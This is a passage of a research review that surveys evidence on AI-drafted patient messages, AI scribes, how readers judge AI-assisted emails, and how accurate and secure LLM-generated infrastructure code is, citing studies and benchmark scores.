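Clinicians don't use most AI-drafted replies to patient messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 American studies, seven of which tested GPT-4 in live hospital records systems. Three of those seven reported how often clinicians used the drafts, and the averages were 12%, 17.5% and 20%. New York University researchers observed more than 55,000 patient messages between October 2023 and August 2024 and also found a rate of about 20%, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

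Doctors can deal with a bad draft quickly and effectively by starting with a blank reply, so the drafts they do use are probably better than average. Even those usually need work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, describes the need for edits before sending as near-universal. Afshar and colleagues (2024), one of the teams in the review, found that clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

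Whether reviewers use a draft also seems to depend on their job. When Afshar's team improved the instructions given to the model, clinicians gave fewer drafts a thumbs down but did not use them more often. Use rose to 35.8% in a later period, after 17 nurses had joined the 27 doctors. In another study, nurses were more likely than doctors to recommend the tool. Nurses may receive simpler questions, for which a standard answer is good enough, or they may be less inclined to reject a draft, and the usage figures don't show which.

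The findings on time are mixed. The New York researchers reported that response times improved by 7%. Garcia and colleagues (2024) found no change in reading or writing time, yet clinicians' scores for workload and exhaustion fell significantly. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. Clinicians felt that they saved time, but there was no objective evidence that they did. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing from scratch. It could also feel easier because the doctor thinks less hard about the answer, and researchers can't tell which explanation is right from a log of times.

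### Results with newer models

GPT-4 is more than three years old, so its drafts are a poor guide to what doctors would receive today. The largest recent study, from July 2026, analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors at Dartmouth Health. The researchers built a tool to measure how closely AI replies matched what doctors would write. They tried it on Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three smaller models, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health.

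The drafts still needed a lot of correction. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that they often ran too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) adds that doctors may spend more time editing a reply than they would writing one. The researchers reduced the editing by 26% with a method called TADPOLE, according to Patient Care (2026).

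The claim about time seems to come from comparing texts, not from timing doctors. A doctor can also reject a poor draft in seconds. Because research takes months to reach a conference, the models were probably not the newest when the results came out.

A draft can be wrong because it leaves out a follow-up question. Suppose a patient writes that her elbow hurts, and the doctor needs to know whether she fell. A draft that goes straight to advice about rest and painkillers may contain nothing false, but it's still the wrong reply. The doctor will notice the omission only by thinking about what to ask, which the draft appeared to have done already.

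### Drafts with planted errors

Researchers who study live messages can count the changes doctors make, but they can't tell how many errors the doctors missed. To find out, they have to deliberately add errors to the drafts.

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues had primary care doctors review AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained planted errors. *Medical Economics* reported that most of the doctors missed significant errors with serious safety implications, and that doctors welcomed the tool as a time-saver.

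This is the most direct evidence that reviewing a draft is not enough to make it safe. The doctors were qualified to recognise the mistakes and had the chance to correct them. But participants in a simulation may read less carefully than they would at work because no real patient can come to harm, or more carefully because they know researchers will look at their answers. The researchers also chose the errors, so the result doesn't measure how often real drafts contain errors.

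Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 draft answers to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. According to Hu and colleagues' summary of the results, about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Newer models may do better. If serious errors become rarer, fewer will reach patients, but a reviewer who has just read fifty good drafts may be less ready for the next bad one.

### British doctors and AI-written notes

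General practitioners in Britain have a related problem with AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the medical note. A note should be easier to check than a drafted message about something the doctor has not yet thought through, because the doctor can compare it with a fresh memory of the consultation and no one is waiting for a reply.

In August 2025, Blease, Kharko and colleagues surveyed 1,003 general practitioners, 141 of whom used an AI scribe (*Ambient AI in primary care*, 2026). Most of these users had Heidi Health. Among all 141, 32% said they found errors often or always, and 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always. Most considered the errors insignificant to moderate, but 14% rated them significant to critical.

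Even so, 80% of users said they spent less time on documentation. Blease and colleagues suggest that doctors treat the note as a draft and that correcting a structured summary is quicker than writing one from scratch. This is plausible, but the doctors estimated their own time savings, and the patient-message studies found that clinicians can feel faster even when their logged time hasn't changed.

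The error figures count only what doctors noticed. Someone who signs notes without reading them would report very few errors, and so would someone with an excellent scribe. The 16% of users in the survey who said they corrected no more than a tenth of their notes could be in either group. The sample is also small and voluntary, so the percentages don't apply to British doctors in general.

Users most often reported trouble when several patients or carers were in the room (38%) or the patient had a complicated history (35%). One doctor complained that scribes "miss important bits". A doctor can notice an omission only by remembering what was left out, which is probably hardest in these consultations because there is more to remember.

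### What rereading catches

When a sender rereads a draft, she compares each sentence with what she already knows. This works well for statements she knows are false, but less well for the other kinds of mistake in the migration email.

| Problem in the draft | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A claim the sender knows is false | The team has agreed a recovery plan | Reading every sentence |
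| A plausible detail she can't confirm from memory | The vendor missed a "critical software update" | The vendor's own messages |
| A promise she has not decided to make | A progress report every Friday | Asking whether she will do it |
| An omission | The old system's licence expires before the new date | A list of key facts written before she opens the draft |

The recovery plan should be the easiest to catch, provided she reads that far. The software update is harder to catch because she knows the vendor was late but may not know exactly why, and the explanation sounds like something a colleague might have told her. Rereading the draft won't tell her whether it's true, because the answer isn't in the draft or in her memory. She has to look it up, as the law firm's librarian did with legislation.

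Several of the Kenyan and Nigerian workers understood this limit. A trainer in the power sector warned that when people use AI outside their own field, "you cannot review it, you cannot check". Another participant used AI to help write a joint proposal on an unfamiliar subject and believed the result went far beyond what many experienced people had contributed. The participant may have been right, but knew too little about the subject to judge well. By contrast, a partner at the law firm immediately saw that answers about Kenyan law were "really Americanised" and missed a case that changed how courts read a statute.

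Omissions are hard to catch, even for an expert, because there is no sentence to disagree with. The draft also influences what the reviewer thinks the message should cover. In Chen's study, doctors' replies became more alike when they used AI drafts. Some of that may be an improvement, since a draft can remind a doctor of standard advice. But it also suggests that people tend to work within the draft, so a doctor who would otherwise have raised something unusual may not think of it. The office workers in Sakai and colleagues' study kept most of the draft's wording, which left them even less room to add anything of their own.

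This is why the sender has to write the list in the last row of the table before she opens the draft. She can then check whether the draft includes all three things the executives need to know. If she reads the draft first, she'll probably judge it by whether anything looks wrong.

### From the clinic to the office

Doctors and office workers both check fluent drafts between other tasks and send them under their own names. The patient-message trials therefore give good reason to doubt that a draft is accurate just because a professional approved it. The trials' numbers are much harder to apply to office work.

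The 20% usage rate in hospitals can't be used to work out whether office workers are more or less likely than doctors to accept a bad draft. A hospital draft appears whether or not the doctor wants one, and ignoring it takes a single click. An office worker has usually asked for the draft and spent some time on the prompt, so she is more likely to keep it even if it's bad. But she also knows what she meant to say before she sees the draft, so she is better at spotting a bad one than a doctor who may not have decided how to answer a patient's message.

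The types of error differ too. A slightly wrong dose is hard to notice even with medical training, but an invented recovery plan should stand out to the person running the project. Managers might therefore catch more of the errors in their own emails than the doctors in the simulation did. This is less likely when the email is about someone else's work, such as a summary of a contract that only the legal department has read.

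The results on time are also mixed. In the experiment by Dillon and colleagues, Copilot reduced the hours people spent on email, but most of the hospital trials showed no clear saving. Copilot did more than draft replies, which may explain the difference. Office workers may also have checked their drafts less than doctors did, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

How an employer uses the saved time could matter as much as the draft. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) argues that doctors who receive clean, confidently worded drafts every day may start proofreading them instead of checking whether they are true. It blames much of this on schedules that assume the AI was right and on productivity targets that count the saved minutes twice. This is an opinion, but the same limit on time applies in any office. If a manager saves an hour on email and her employer fills it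 with other work, she has no time left to open the vendor's messages.

An employer could use the simulation's method to test how well its own staff check drafts. It could give managers a handful of drafts about their own projects in a test mailbox, with a wrong date in one, an invented promise in another and a key fact missing from a third, and count how many of these errors they fix before sending.

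## How recipients judge messages written with AI

The manager can make every sentence of her payroll email true by deleting the invented recovery plan and confirming the new date before she sends it. An executive who learns that an AI assistant wrote it may still think less of her, because people read a message partly to learn about its sender. An apology suggests that she regrets the delay and has thought about the people it affects, but it is weaker evidence of either if a one-line prompt could have produced it.

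### What an AI label does to an apology

In the first experiment in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025), 119 people imagined working with a friend, John, on a neighbourhood event that drew harsh criticism. John then sent them a message that either apologised to them or blamed them. Half the participants also saw a line saying that AI had helped to write parts of the message.

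Participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write like this. The researchers divided the "warm" rating by the sum of the two. A result of 0.5 means the message gives no evidence of whether John is warm or cold. Without the label, the apology averaged 0.75 and the blame 0.39. With the label, both averaged 0.50, although the change for the blame message was small enough to be chance.

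A second experiment, with 280 people, added a message of thanks and a boast. Participants rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

| John's message | Without the AI label | With the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The drops in warmth for thanks and apologies are too large to be due to chance, but the small rises for the boast and the blame could be. This suggests that participants didn't simply dislike anyone who used AI, since John would then have seemed colder in all four cases. Most assumed that he had needed help finding the right words, and few thought he didn't care. However, his average competence rating fell from 4.70 to 4.09.

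### Congratulations from a supervisor

John was a fictional friend, and people may expect something different from a boss. Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman, who study business communication, tested this in 2025 with 1,158 full-time professionals in the United States who spent at least half their working time on a computer. *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* (Dolan, 2025) describes the design. Each participant read one of eight scenarios about an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. The sender was the participant in some scenarios and a supervisor in others. The AI's part ranged from light editing to writing most of the message from a short prompt. Some participants could also see the prompt.

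USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications* reports that researchers highlighted the passages that AI had written or edited. Participants then answered questions about who the real author was, how effective and professional the message seemed, and how sincere, caring and confident the sender seemed. They also said how comfortable they were with this use of AI and explained in their own words whether authorship mattered.

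The table gives the results for supervisors. The authorship figures come from Dolan and the others from University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*

| Participants who agreed that | Light AI help | Heavy AI help |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor was the author | 93% | 25% (prompt not shown) |
| The supervisor was sincere | 83% | 40–52% |
| The message was professional | 95% | 69–73% |

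Participants rated the email no less effective when it was written with heavy AI help, and sometimes slightly more effective. Most also said they were comfortable with a supervisor using AI this way. Yet in written comments, many called this use of AI lazy, insincere or dishonest, and Cardon told Dolan that the strength of feeling was the biggest surprise. Employees could therefore tell a manager that they don't mind AI-written emails and still doubt her sincerity.

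Participants were much easier on themselves, rating their own use of AI about the same however much it had written. Cardon's explanation, in USC Marshall's article, is that people assume they would read through their own email and make sure it sounded like them, but picture a manager who didn't want to take the time to think the message through. If he is right, readers penalize managers partly because they can't see whether the draft was checked and assume it wasn't. A manager who carefully corrects a draft might therefore get no credit for it. Showing participants a draft that the manager had visibly reworked would be a good test of his explanation.

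### Why an earlier study looked better for AI

The same two researchers, Coman and Cardon, had published more encouraging results in 2024. In *Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing*, they showed 887 working adults three types of message written by ChatGPT or a Google tool, and told only some of them that AI was involved. Participants consistently rated the messages professional, effective and efficient, whether or not they had been told. Some of the groups that had been told rated the messages slightly less sincere and caring, particularly ChatGPT's.

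Both results can hold because someone can admire an email and still doubt that the sender meant it. The 2024 study mainly asked about the messages, while the 2025 study also asked people to judge a supervisor. The 2025 study also used a congratulatory email, and people value congratulations largely because they show that the boss noticed. The two studies roughly agree on the quality of the writing, since about seven in ten participants in 2025 still called the heavily assisted email professional.

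In the 2025 study, the share of people who found a supervisor's message professional was more than 20 percentage points lower with heavy AI help than with light help. Their irritation with the supervisor probably also affected how they saw the text.

### Telling the reader

Admitting that AI helped write a message may make recipients trust the sender less. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments in which participants consistently had less trust in people who admitted to using AI than in people who said nothing. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The people admitting to AI use included supervisors, subordinates, professors and analysts. Trust fell even when the admission was reworded or compulsory, though it fell less among participants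 who liked technology. It fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the person admitted it.

Schilke and Reimann attribute this to doubts about legitimacy, meaning whether using AI is a proper way to do the job. Those doubts may depend on how much the AI did. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (*The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, 2026) showed 547 people a work email or a social media post in favour of remote work. They told participants that the sender, "JT", had written it alone, that JT had used AI to refine and present his or her thoughts, or that AI had written it without JT's help or oversight.

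For the work email, average trust in JT was 5.53 out of 7 when JT wrote alone and 5.38 with AI assistance, a difference that could easily be chance. It fell to 4.11 when AI did everything. People were about as willing to rely on the information in the assisted email as in the one JT wrote alone. On social media, AI assistance did reduce trust, from 5.59 to 4.80.

This is good news for a manager who uses AI to tidy her own argument. It is weaker evidence about a draft that AI wrote from one sentence and she then checked carefully. Nobody reviewed the fully AI-written email, so the experiment can't separate the effect of AI writing the whole email from the effect of the missing review.

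Participants thought it important to disclose AI help (5.40 on a seven-point scale), but expected that seeing such a disclosure would barely change their own view of a text. This was roughly true for the AI-assisted work email but not for the AI-assisted social media post. Sahebi and colleagues warn that people who want openness but penalise it give senders a reason not to disclose.

The form of the disclosure may also matter. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment on news articles, found that only some ways of disclosing AI use lowered readers' trust. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, reports that people preferred open AI use to secret use when they compared the two directly. Recipients of real email can rarely make that comparison, because they don't know about the secret use.

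### Readers who don't know

Most emails have no label showing whether AI was used. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 American adults to imagine an email from someone called Alex. The email was a friend's thank-you note, a nanny's application, a job applicant's cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence, and the researchers combined the ratings into one score that averaged about zero.

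| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing about how Alex wrote it | 0.43 |
| It might be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

People who knew nothing about the email's origin judged Alex as if no AI were involved. Telling people that AI might have written the email lowered the score by only 0.26, about a fifth of the 1.33 gap between a human email and an AI one. On average, they reacted as if the chance that AI wrote it were about one in five. Nearly half of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

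According to the University of Florida article, employees can often detect AI-generated text. Cardon and Coman highlighted the AI passages for their participants, so their study can't show this. Cardon also says that people in earlier research struggled to tell AI text from human text. The fall in perceived sincerity from 83% to between 40% and 52% therefore estimates the damage when employees know what the AI did. The average AI-assisted email probably does much less harm to the sender, because most readers don't suspect that AI was used.

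A manager who hides her use of AI for this reason has many chances to give herself away if she writes to the same team every week. She might leave a placeholder in a message of congratulations, or share her screen with the chat window open. If Schilke and Reimann are right, she would lose more trust by being found out than by disclosing it herself. Her employer or the law may also require her to disclose it.

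All of these experiments used imaginary senders and asked people for their opinions. Participants didn't have to decide whether to work late for the supervisor or forgive a real colleague, so the experiments didn't measure how much a lower sincerity rating changes behaviour. People may also react more strongly to a single email in a survey than to the same email among forty others in their inbox.

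In an older experiment on conversations between people, Dolan (2023) reports in *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy*, those who chatted with the help of AI-suggested replies used more positive language and thought better of each other. But when people suspected their partner of using the suggestions, they thought worse of the partner. Short suggested replies are very different from whole emails, but the result supports the view that suspicion of AI use lowers people's opinion of the sender, while the wording itself can improve it.

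### When the message wastes the reader's time

A more practical reason a reader might resent an AI-written message is that it says very little. BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab use the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks good but has too little substance to move a task forward (MacLellan, 2025). In September 2025 they published a survey on workslop among 1,150 full-time American desk workers.

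Of those surveyed, 40% had received "workslop", or low-quality AI-generated work, in the previous month, and they said each case took about two hours to sort out. They estimated that workslop made up 15.4% of the work content they received, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. Most of it came from colleagues, but 18% went from staff to managers. Recipients saw the senders as less creative, capable and reliable afterwards, according to 404 Media's *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable*.

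BetterUp's survey puts the cost of workslop at $186 a month per employee, and at $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. These figures are consistent only if the $186 applies just to the 40% who had received workslop, since $186 a month for all 10,000 people comes to about $22 million a year.

The figures also depend on workers' memories and their guesses about which work came from AI. Since readers are poor at recognising AI text, some of the bad work they blamed on AI was probably done by people, while good AI work went unnoticed. BetterUp also has a commercial interest, because it presents its own product as a remedy. The survey is fair evidence that many workers are annoyed by empty documents they blame on AI, but it can't show how much of the emptiness AI caused.

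The complaint is easy to believe, though. The executives needed a date and a reason from the payroll email, but the assistant produced four paragraphs. If ten executives each spend an extra minute finding the date, they lose ten minutes in total, which may be more than the manager saved.

### Whether the penalty is fading

People may object less to AI-written messages as they send more of them themselves. Schilke and Reimann say in an article for the University of Arizona that it is unclear whether the penalty will fade.

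Zhu and Molnar's second experiment comes closest to a test over time. They ran it seven months after the first, with 654 new participants and different messages, including texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, reports that people still rated known AI users lower and still suspected nothing when nobody mentioned AI. People who often sent AI-written messages were no more suspicious than others. However, seven months is a short time for a social norm to change, and both experiments took place before much of the recent growth in AI use.

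Evidence is mixed on whether people more familiar with AI judge AI-assisted writing more favorably. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 261 Japanese readers, found that those who knew more about AI were more tolerant of it. In Coman and Cardon's earlier study, people who used AI more at work were more likely to see AI-assisted writing as authentic. But when Sahebi and colleagues took experience with AI into account, their main results did not change. These comparisons are a weak basis for predicting how attitudes will change, because familiarity could make people more tolerant, or tolerant people could be more likely to use AI.

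Cardon expects people to become suspicious of everything they read as AI text becomes impossible to distinguish from human text. Zhu and Molnar found no sign of this by the middle of 2025.

### Writers who need the help

Most of these experiments show everyone the same text and change only what they know about its origin. This isolates the effect of the label but leaves out the main benefit of AI for someone who writes poorly or works in a second language. Without AI, such a person would send a worse email, and readers might hold that against them too. Professionals in Cardon and Coman's 2025 study generally agreed that AI can remove grammatical mistakes that damage a manager's credibility, according to HR Dive. For the sales lead with dyslexia who used AI for most emails, the overall effect could well be positive even if clients knew.

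Readers seem to make some allowance for AI help with language. Zhu and Molnar describe a 2023 experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which people found AI-assisted apologies less sincere and were less willing to forgive the sender. The effect was milder when the sender had used AI only to translate or correct the grammar. A second-language writer could therefore write an apology in her own language and ask the assistant to translate it. If a colleague asks, she can explain that the apology is hers and that AI only translated it, which most people would probably accept.

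Secrecy about AI use is also unfair to people who can't or won't use it. Molnar points out that heavy users can seem more articulate than they are, at little risk, which makes non-users look worse by comparison.

### Which messages to delegate

The most useful distinction is between informational messages, which people read for the facts, and relational messages, which people read for what the sender thinks or feels about them. Nakano and colleagues tested both kinds by asking readers to rate the writers of texts ranging from an equipment tutorial to a letter of thanks. They then told the readers that AI had written or edited anywhere from none to all of the sentences, though AI had in fact written every text. Trust in the writer fell as the stated share of AI rose, and it fell most for personal messages.

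The readers also explained their ratings. The table compares how often they made three complaints about personal messages and about factual descriptions, based on roughly 165 ratings of each.

| Complaint | Personal messages | Factual descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| AI was inappropriate here | 29 | 4 |
| The text lost its warmth or sincerity | 22 | 7 |
| The writer seemed less credible or expert | 7 | 39 |

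With factual writing, people worried less about sincerity and more about whether the writer knew the subject. One reader said it was hard to trust an author who might not have verified the information. Someone who has AI draft a factual email should therefore be able to answer questions about anything in it.

With that condition, the evidence supports using AI for meeting reminders, routine announcements and status updates. The University of Florida reports the same advice from Cardon and Coman's work. The University of Kent's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* describes a similar pattern outside the office, with people criticising AI use far less for schedules and recipes than for personal messages.

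Managers should write praise, condolences, apologies and personal feedback themselves, and use AI at most to correct the language. Cardon includes performance reviews in this group. They contain plenty of facts, but the employee also wants to know that her manager has thought about her work.

Many work emails are both informational and relational. In the payroll email, the assistant can set out the new date and the reason for the delay, but the manager should write the apology, which doesn't need to be elegant. One of Nakano's readers said of a letter to a friend in hospital that a few words of encouragement in the writer's own voice would have been enough.

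## How models write infrastructure code, and how often it is right

Researchers can test generated deployment scripts by machine because a script works or fails regardless of who wrote it, whereas recipients judge an email partly by its author. Scores on several such tests published since 2024 range from under 10% to 98%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what each test counts as correct.

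### What the model receives and what it must produce

An engineer who wants a database for an ordering service asks the assistant for it in a sentence. In a coding tool, the assistant can usually also read the other files in the project. It rarely has information about the current state of the cloud account, such as which networks exist or what a colleague changed by hand last week, unless it is an agent with permission to look.

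A model writing infrastructure code has to name every setting exactly as the provider's software expects. Those names change, and a model trained on old code may use outdated ones. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller open models described Amazon storage in a form that current versions of Terraform's Amazon plug-in no longer accept.

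Infrastructure code also needs values that the model may not have been given. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, report that the most common error in their tests, at 14.7% of the total, was a file that required a value, typically something like a network name or a login key, but didn't supply it. The researchers suspect that models write files as if these things already exist in the account. In a real company they often do, and an engineer would type in the names, but the test account was empty.

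Most of the tests require a new file. *Multi-IaC-Eval* (Davidson, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also includes changes to existing files, and *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) includes only changes, which is closer to what engineers do most days. Tarasova and colleagues never deploy the result, and Zhang and colleagues deploy into an empty account, so neither set of scores measures how often a model's edit would delete a working database, as the change to the administrator's login would.

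### Four standards of correctness

Researchers use "correct" in at least four senses. The table applies them to the file for the "orders" database.

| Standard | What it requires | How the "orders" file could fail |
|---|---|---|
| It parses | The tool can read the file and recognises every setting | A bracket is missing, or the model made up a setting |
| It deploys | The cloud provider accepts the request and builds everything in the file | The provider doesn't offer that size of machine in the chosen region |
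| It does what was asked | The result matches the request | The disk holds 50 gigabytes, but the engineer asked for 500 |
| It is secure | The settings don't expose the system or its data needlessly | The database is open to the public internet |

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 42.7% of the files that parsed correctly then failed to deploy. In *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs*, Qiu, Kon and colleagues attribute such failures to a gap between the IaC language and the cloud's requirements, so a file can follow all the language's rules and still break one of the provider's.

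Terraform's plan command is a stricter test than parsing but a weaker one than deployment. Vargas and colleagues ran it on files that had already passed the syntax check. For the three large commercial models in their study, 73% to 89% of those files produced a plan. Across all seven models, 346 of the 413 failures were again due to missing values, which the person running the command could often supply. Failures on the other standards are harder for that person to fix, because a database that is open to the internet or has the wrong amount of disk still deploys without an error.

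### IaC-Eval and the 19% of 2024

The best-known early benchmark is IaC-Eval, which Kon, Liu and colleagues published in 2024. It contains 458 requests for Amazon infrastructure. A model's Terraform passed if it produced a valid plan and satisfied rules describing the requested infrastructure, which was never built in a real account.

GPT-4 passed 19.36% of the tasks with one attempt at each, according to Tarasova and colleagues' summary, but scored 86.6% on EvalPlus, a test of ordinary programming. Kon and colleagues link the low score to the wide variety of cloud services and the relative scarcity of public infrastructure code for models to learn from. The 19% figure is dated, since GPT-4 came out in 2023.

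For *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code* (2026), Hase, Wang and colleagues gave the same 458 requests to eleven models, the newest from December 2025. When a file failed the syntax check, the model received the error and tried again, up to five attempts in all. With these retries, 80–90% of the files from some of the recent models passed, even on the more complex tasks.

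The gap between 19% and 90% does not measure how much models improved, because Hase and colleagues checked only whether the code parsed, while Kon and colleagues also required the plan to match the request. Older models could already write code that parsed when they got feedback. When Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 on IaC-Eval and checked only the syntax, it passed 79.7% of the tasks on the first attempt and all of them by the seventh.

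Hase and colleagues separately asked GPT-5.1 to score how well each file matched the intent of the request, from one to five. Most files from the newer OpenAI models got a five, but this is weak evidence because, as the researchers warn, an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. They also counted resources and found that newer models tended to include more that were not in the reference answer. Some of these may be useful, but each is another resource to pay for and check.

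### Deployment after repeated feedback

Zhang and colleagues went further than IaC-Eval by deploying the generated files. Their benchmark, DPIaC-Eval, has 153 tasks covering 58 Amazon services. They used CloudFormation, Amazon's own IaC tool, because it can remove everything a test creates, which makes hundreds of deployments practical.

Each file goes through a format check, then a syntax check, then a real deployment. If it fails, the model is told which check failed and writes a new version. After two such hints, it receives the full error message for up to four more attempts, so it has six attempts at each check. *Using a Feedback Loop for LLM-based Infrastructure as Code Generation* (Palavalli and Santolucito, 2024) had used a similar loop with errors and warnings from a syntax checker.

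The model also keeps the whole conversation. When the researchers instead showed Claude 3.5 only the latest file and error, it needed an average of 5.41 attempts rather than 4.55, and it often reintroduced mistakes it had already corrected.

Zhang and colleagues score the loop with passItr@n, the share of tasks for which the model has produced a deployable file by attempt n. PassItr@25 differs from pass@25, which gives the model 25 separate tries with no feedback between them. The middle column below shows the average for the six models tested, all from early 2025 or before.

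| Attempts allowed | Tasks deployed | Average gain per extra attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.6% | |
| 5 | 51.6% | 6.8 points |
| 10 | 70.7% | 3.8 points |
| 15 | 74.8% | 0.8 points |

Each further round of feedback helps less. Up to the tenth attempt, this is mostly because fewer tasks are left to fix, as the models solved about a tenth of the remaining tasks at each attempt. After that, they solved only about 3% of those left per attempt, partly because these tasks were presumably the hardest and partly because the test made a model stop once it had used up its six attempts at one check.

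The average hides large differences between models. Claude 3.5 reached 95.5% by the fifteenth attempt, which made a long feedback loop worthwhile. GPT-4o stayed at about 55% from the tenth attempt on, so further feedback was of little use.

All six models exceeded 90% on passItr@25, but only the two Claude models did so without human help, and both reached 98% with it. The help came from a cloud engineer who looked at the error messages, the web and the reference answers, then wrote specific corrections, such as which address range to add to a network. The other four models passed 90% only with help from this engineer, who had seen the solution. Someone asking for infrastructure that doesn't exist yet has no such expert to help.

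### What 90%, 25.2% and 8.4% measure

Zhang and colleagues also report two figures much lower than the deployment result, 25.2% for matching the user's intent and 8.4% for security. The three percentages come from different sets of files and have different pass marks, so they don't mean that nine in ten files work, one in four does what was asked and one in twelve is safe.

To test whether the files matched the intent of the request, the researchers sampled 51 tasks at random. An expert listed the resources each file had to contain and their required settings. On average, 58.8% of files had all the resources and 40.5% had all the settings, but only 25.2% had both. A file could fail if it met the request in a way the expert hadn't listed, so the measure is probably a little harsh. Even so, an engineer would have had a lot to correct in these files.

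To check security, the researchers ran Checkov, a static scanner, on files that had deployed. Of the files to which at least one policy applied, 8.4% passed every policy that applied to them. If files with no applicable policy count as passes, the figure rises to 20.2%. The models satisfied 75.3% of the individual policies.

The 75.3% and 8.4% figures are compatible. If a file had an independent 75.3% chance of passing each of nine checks, it would pass all nine only about 8% of the time. Real checks aren't independent, but the arithmetic shows how requiring a file to pass every check turns a moderate failure rate into a much higher one. The 8.4% figure also doesn't show how serious the failures are, since a file can fail because of one trivial omission or a publicly accessible database.

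### How serious the security problems are

Hase and colleagues also used Checkov and typically found between five and fifteen violations per file. None were rated "critical" in severity and about 70% were "info" or "low", but about 30% were "medium" or "high", or a few in a typical file.

Newer models did not have fewer violations. GPT-5.1-codex-mini, from November 2025, had 3,440 across the whole test, compared with 2,227 for CodeLlama, an older and much weaker model. One reason is that models that built more resources had more settings to get wrong. Checkov also can't scan a file that doesn't parse, so a model that writes a lot of broken code can look safer than it is.

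Asking for security in the prompt helps, sometimes a lot. Vargas and colleagues gave models 17 tasks involving Amazon storage, encryption keys and networks, with three levels of security instruction. They scanned the results with Checkov and with Trivy, another scanner, which they set to ignore minor findings. When the prompt didn't mention security, 4 of Claude Opus 4's 134 files passed Trivy. With general guidance, such as to encrypt data and block public access, 102 passed. When the prompt listed the exact checks, 124 passed.

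More detail did not always help. GPT-5.4 went from 2 passes to 51 with general guidance, but only to 24 with the detailed list. The researchers say the list led it to produce more complicated designs, which Trivy scored lower. The four small open models hardly responded to security instructions.

Checkov was much stricter. Even when the prompt named its checks, Claude Opus 4 produced only 31 fully compliant files out of 134, and the other two large models produced two each. But the most frequent failures were missing notifications about changes to stored files and no second copy of the data in another region. A company may reasonably decide not to pay for a second copy. A low Checkov pass rate is a good reason to read the findings, but it doesn't measure how many systems an attacker could enter.

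### Comparison with code written by people

People write insecure infrastructure code too. *GENSIAC* (Li, Grella et al., 2025) cites a large study in which between 10.4% and 40.1% of scripts, depending on the project, contained at least one security weakness. Scanner findings on AI code therefore need to be compared with findings on human-written code, and most of these studies don't make that comparison.

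In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) had nine models, some in several reasoning modes, write infrastructure code for 100 scenarios. He ran three scanners on the 1,196 generated files and on 634 human-written files from public collections of infrastructure code. Because short files tend to have more findings per resource, he compared files of similar size. For every combination of model and reasoning mode, the generated code had between 3.2 and 3.9 times as many findings per resource as the human code.

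The difference was greatest in the shortest files. It was a factor of 4.9 in files that declared a single resource, like the "orders" database, but only 1.4 in files with twenty or more, where it could be due to chance. Shaw points out that people are least likely to review a short file carefully, because it looks obviously correct.

Shaw acknowledges a serious problem with the prompts. Of the 100 scenarios, 52 asked for something insecure, such as a machine with its remote-login port open, and insecure code is not a mistake when the prompt asks for it. Without those scenarios, the generated code still had between 2.4 and 3.9 times as many findings. Only 15 scenarios, like many real requests, didn't mention security at all. For those the ratio was 4.0, but it dropped to 2.5 when an outside auditor sorted the prompts differently.

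The human files also came from collections of reference and production-style code, which are probably tidier than what a hurried engineer writes. The study is fairly good evidence that generated files have more findings than decent public examples, but poor evidence of the exact ratio. It doesn't show that an AI assistant would make a particular company's code worse.

Shaw also tested whether more reasoning helps. With extended thinking on, which lets the model work through a problem before answering, Claude Opus 4.6 produced about 13% fewer findings per resource on simple tasks. Prompting it to reason step by step made no detectable difference. A 13% cut would not close a gap of this size, though a larger effect may be possible, since the model used very little of the extra thinking it was allowed.

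### Training a model to recognise weaknesses

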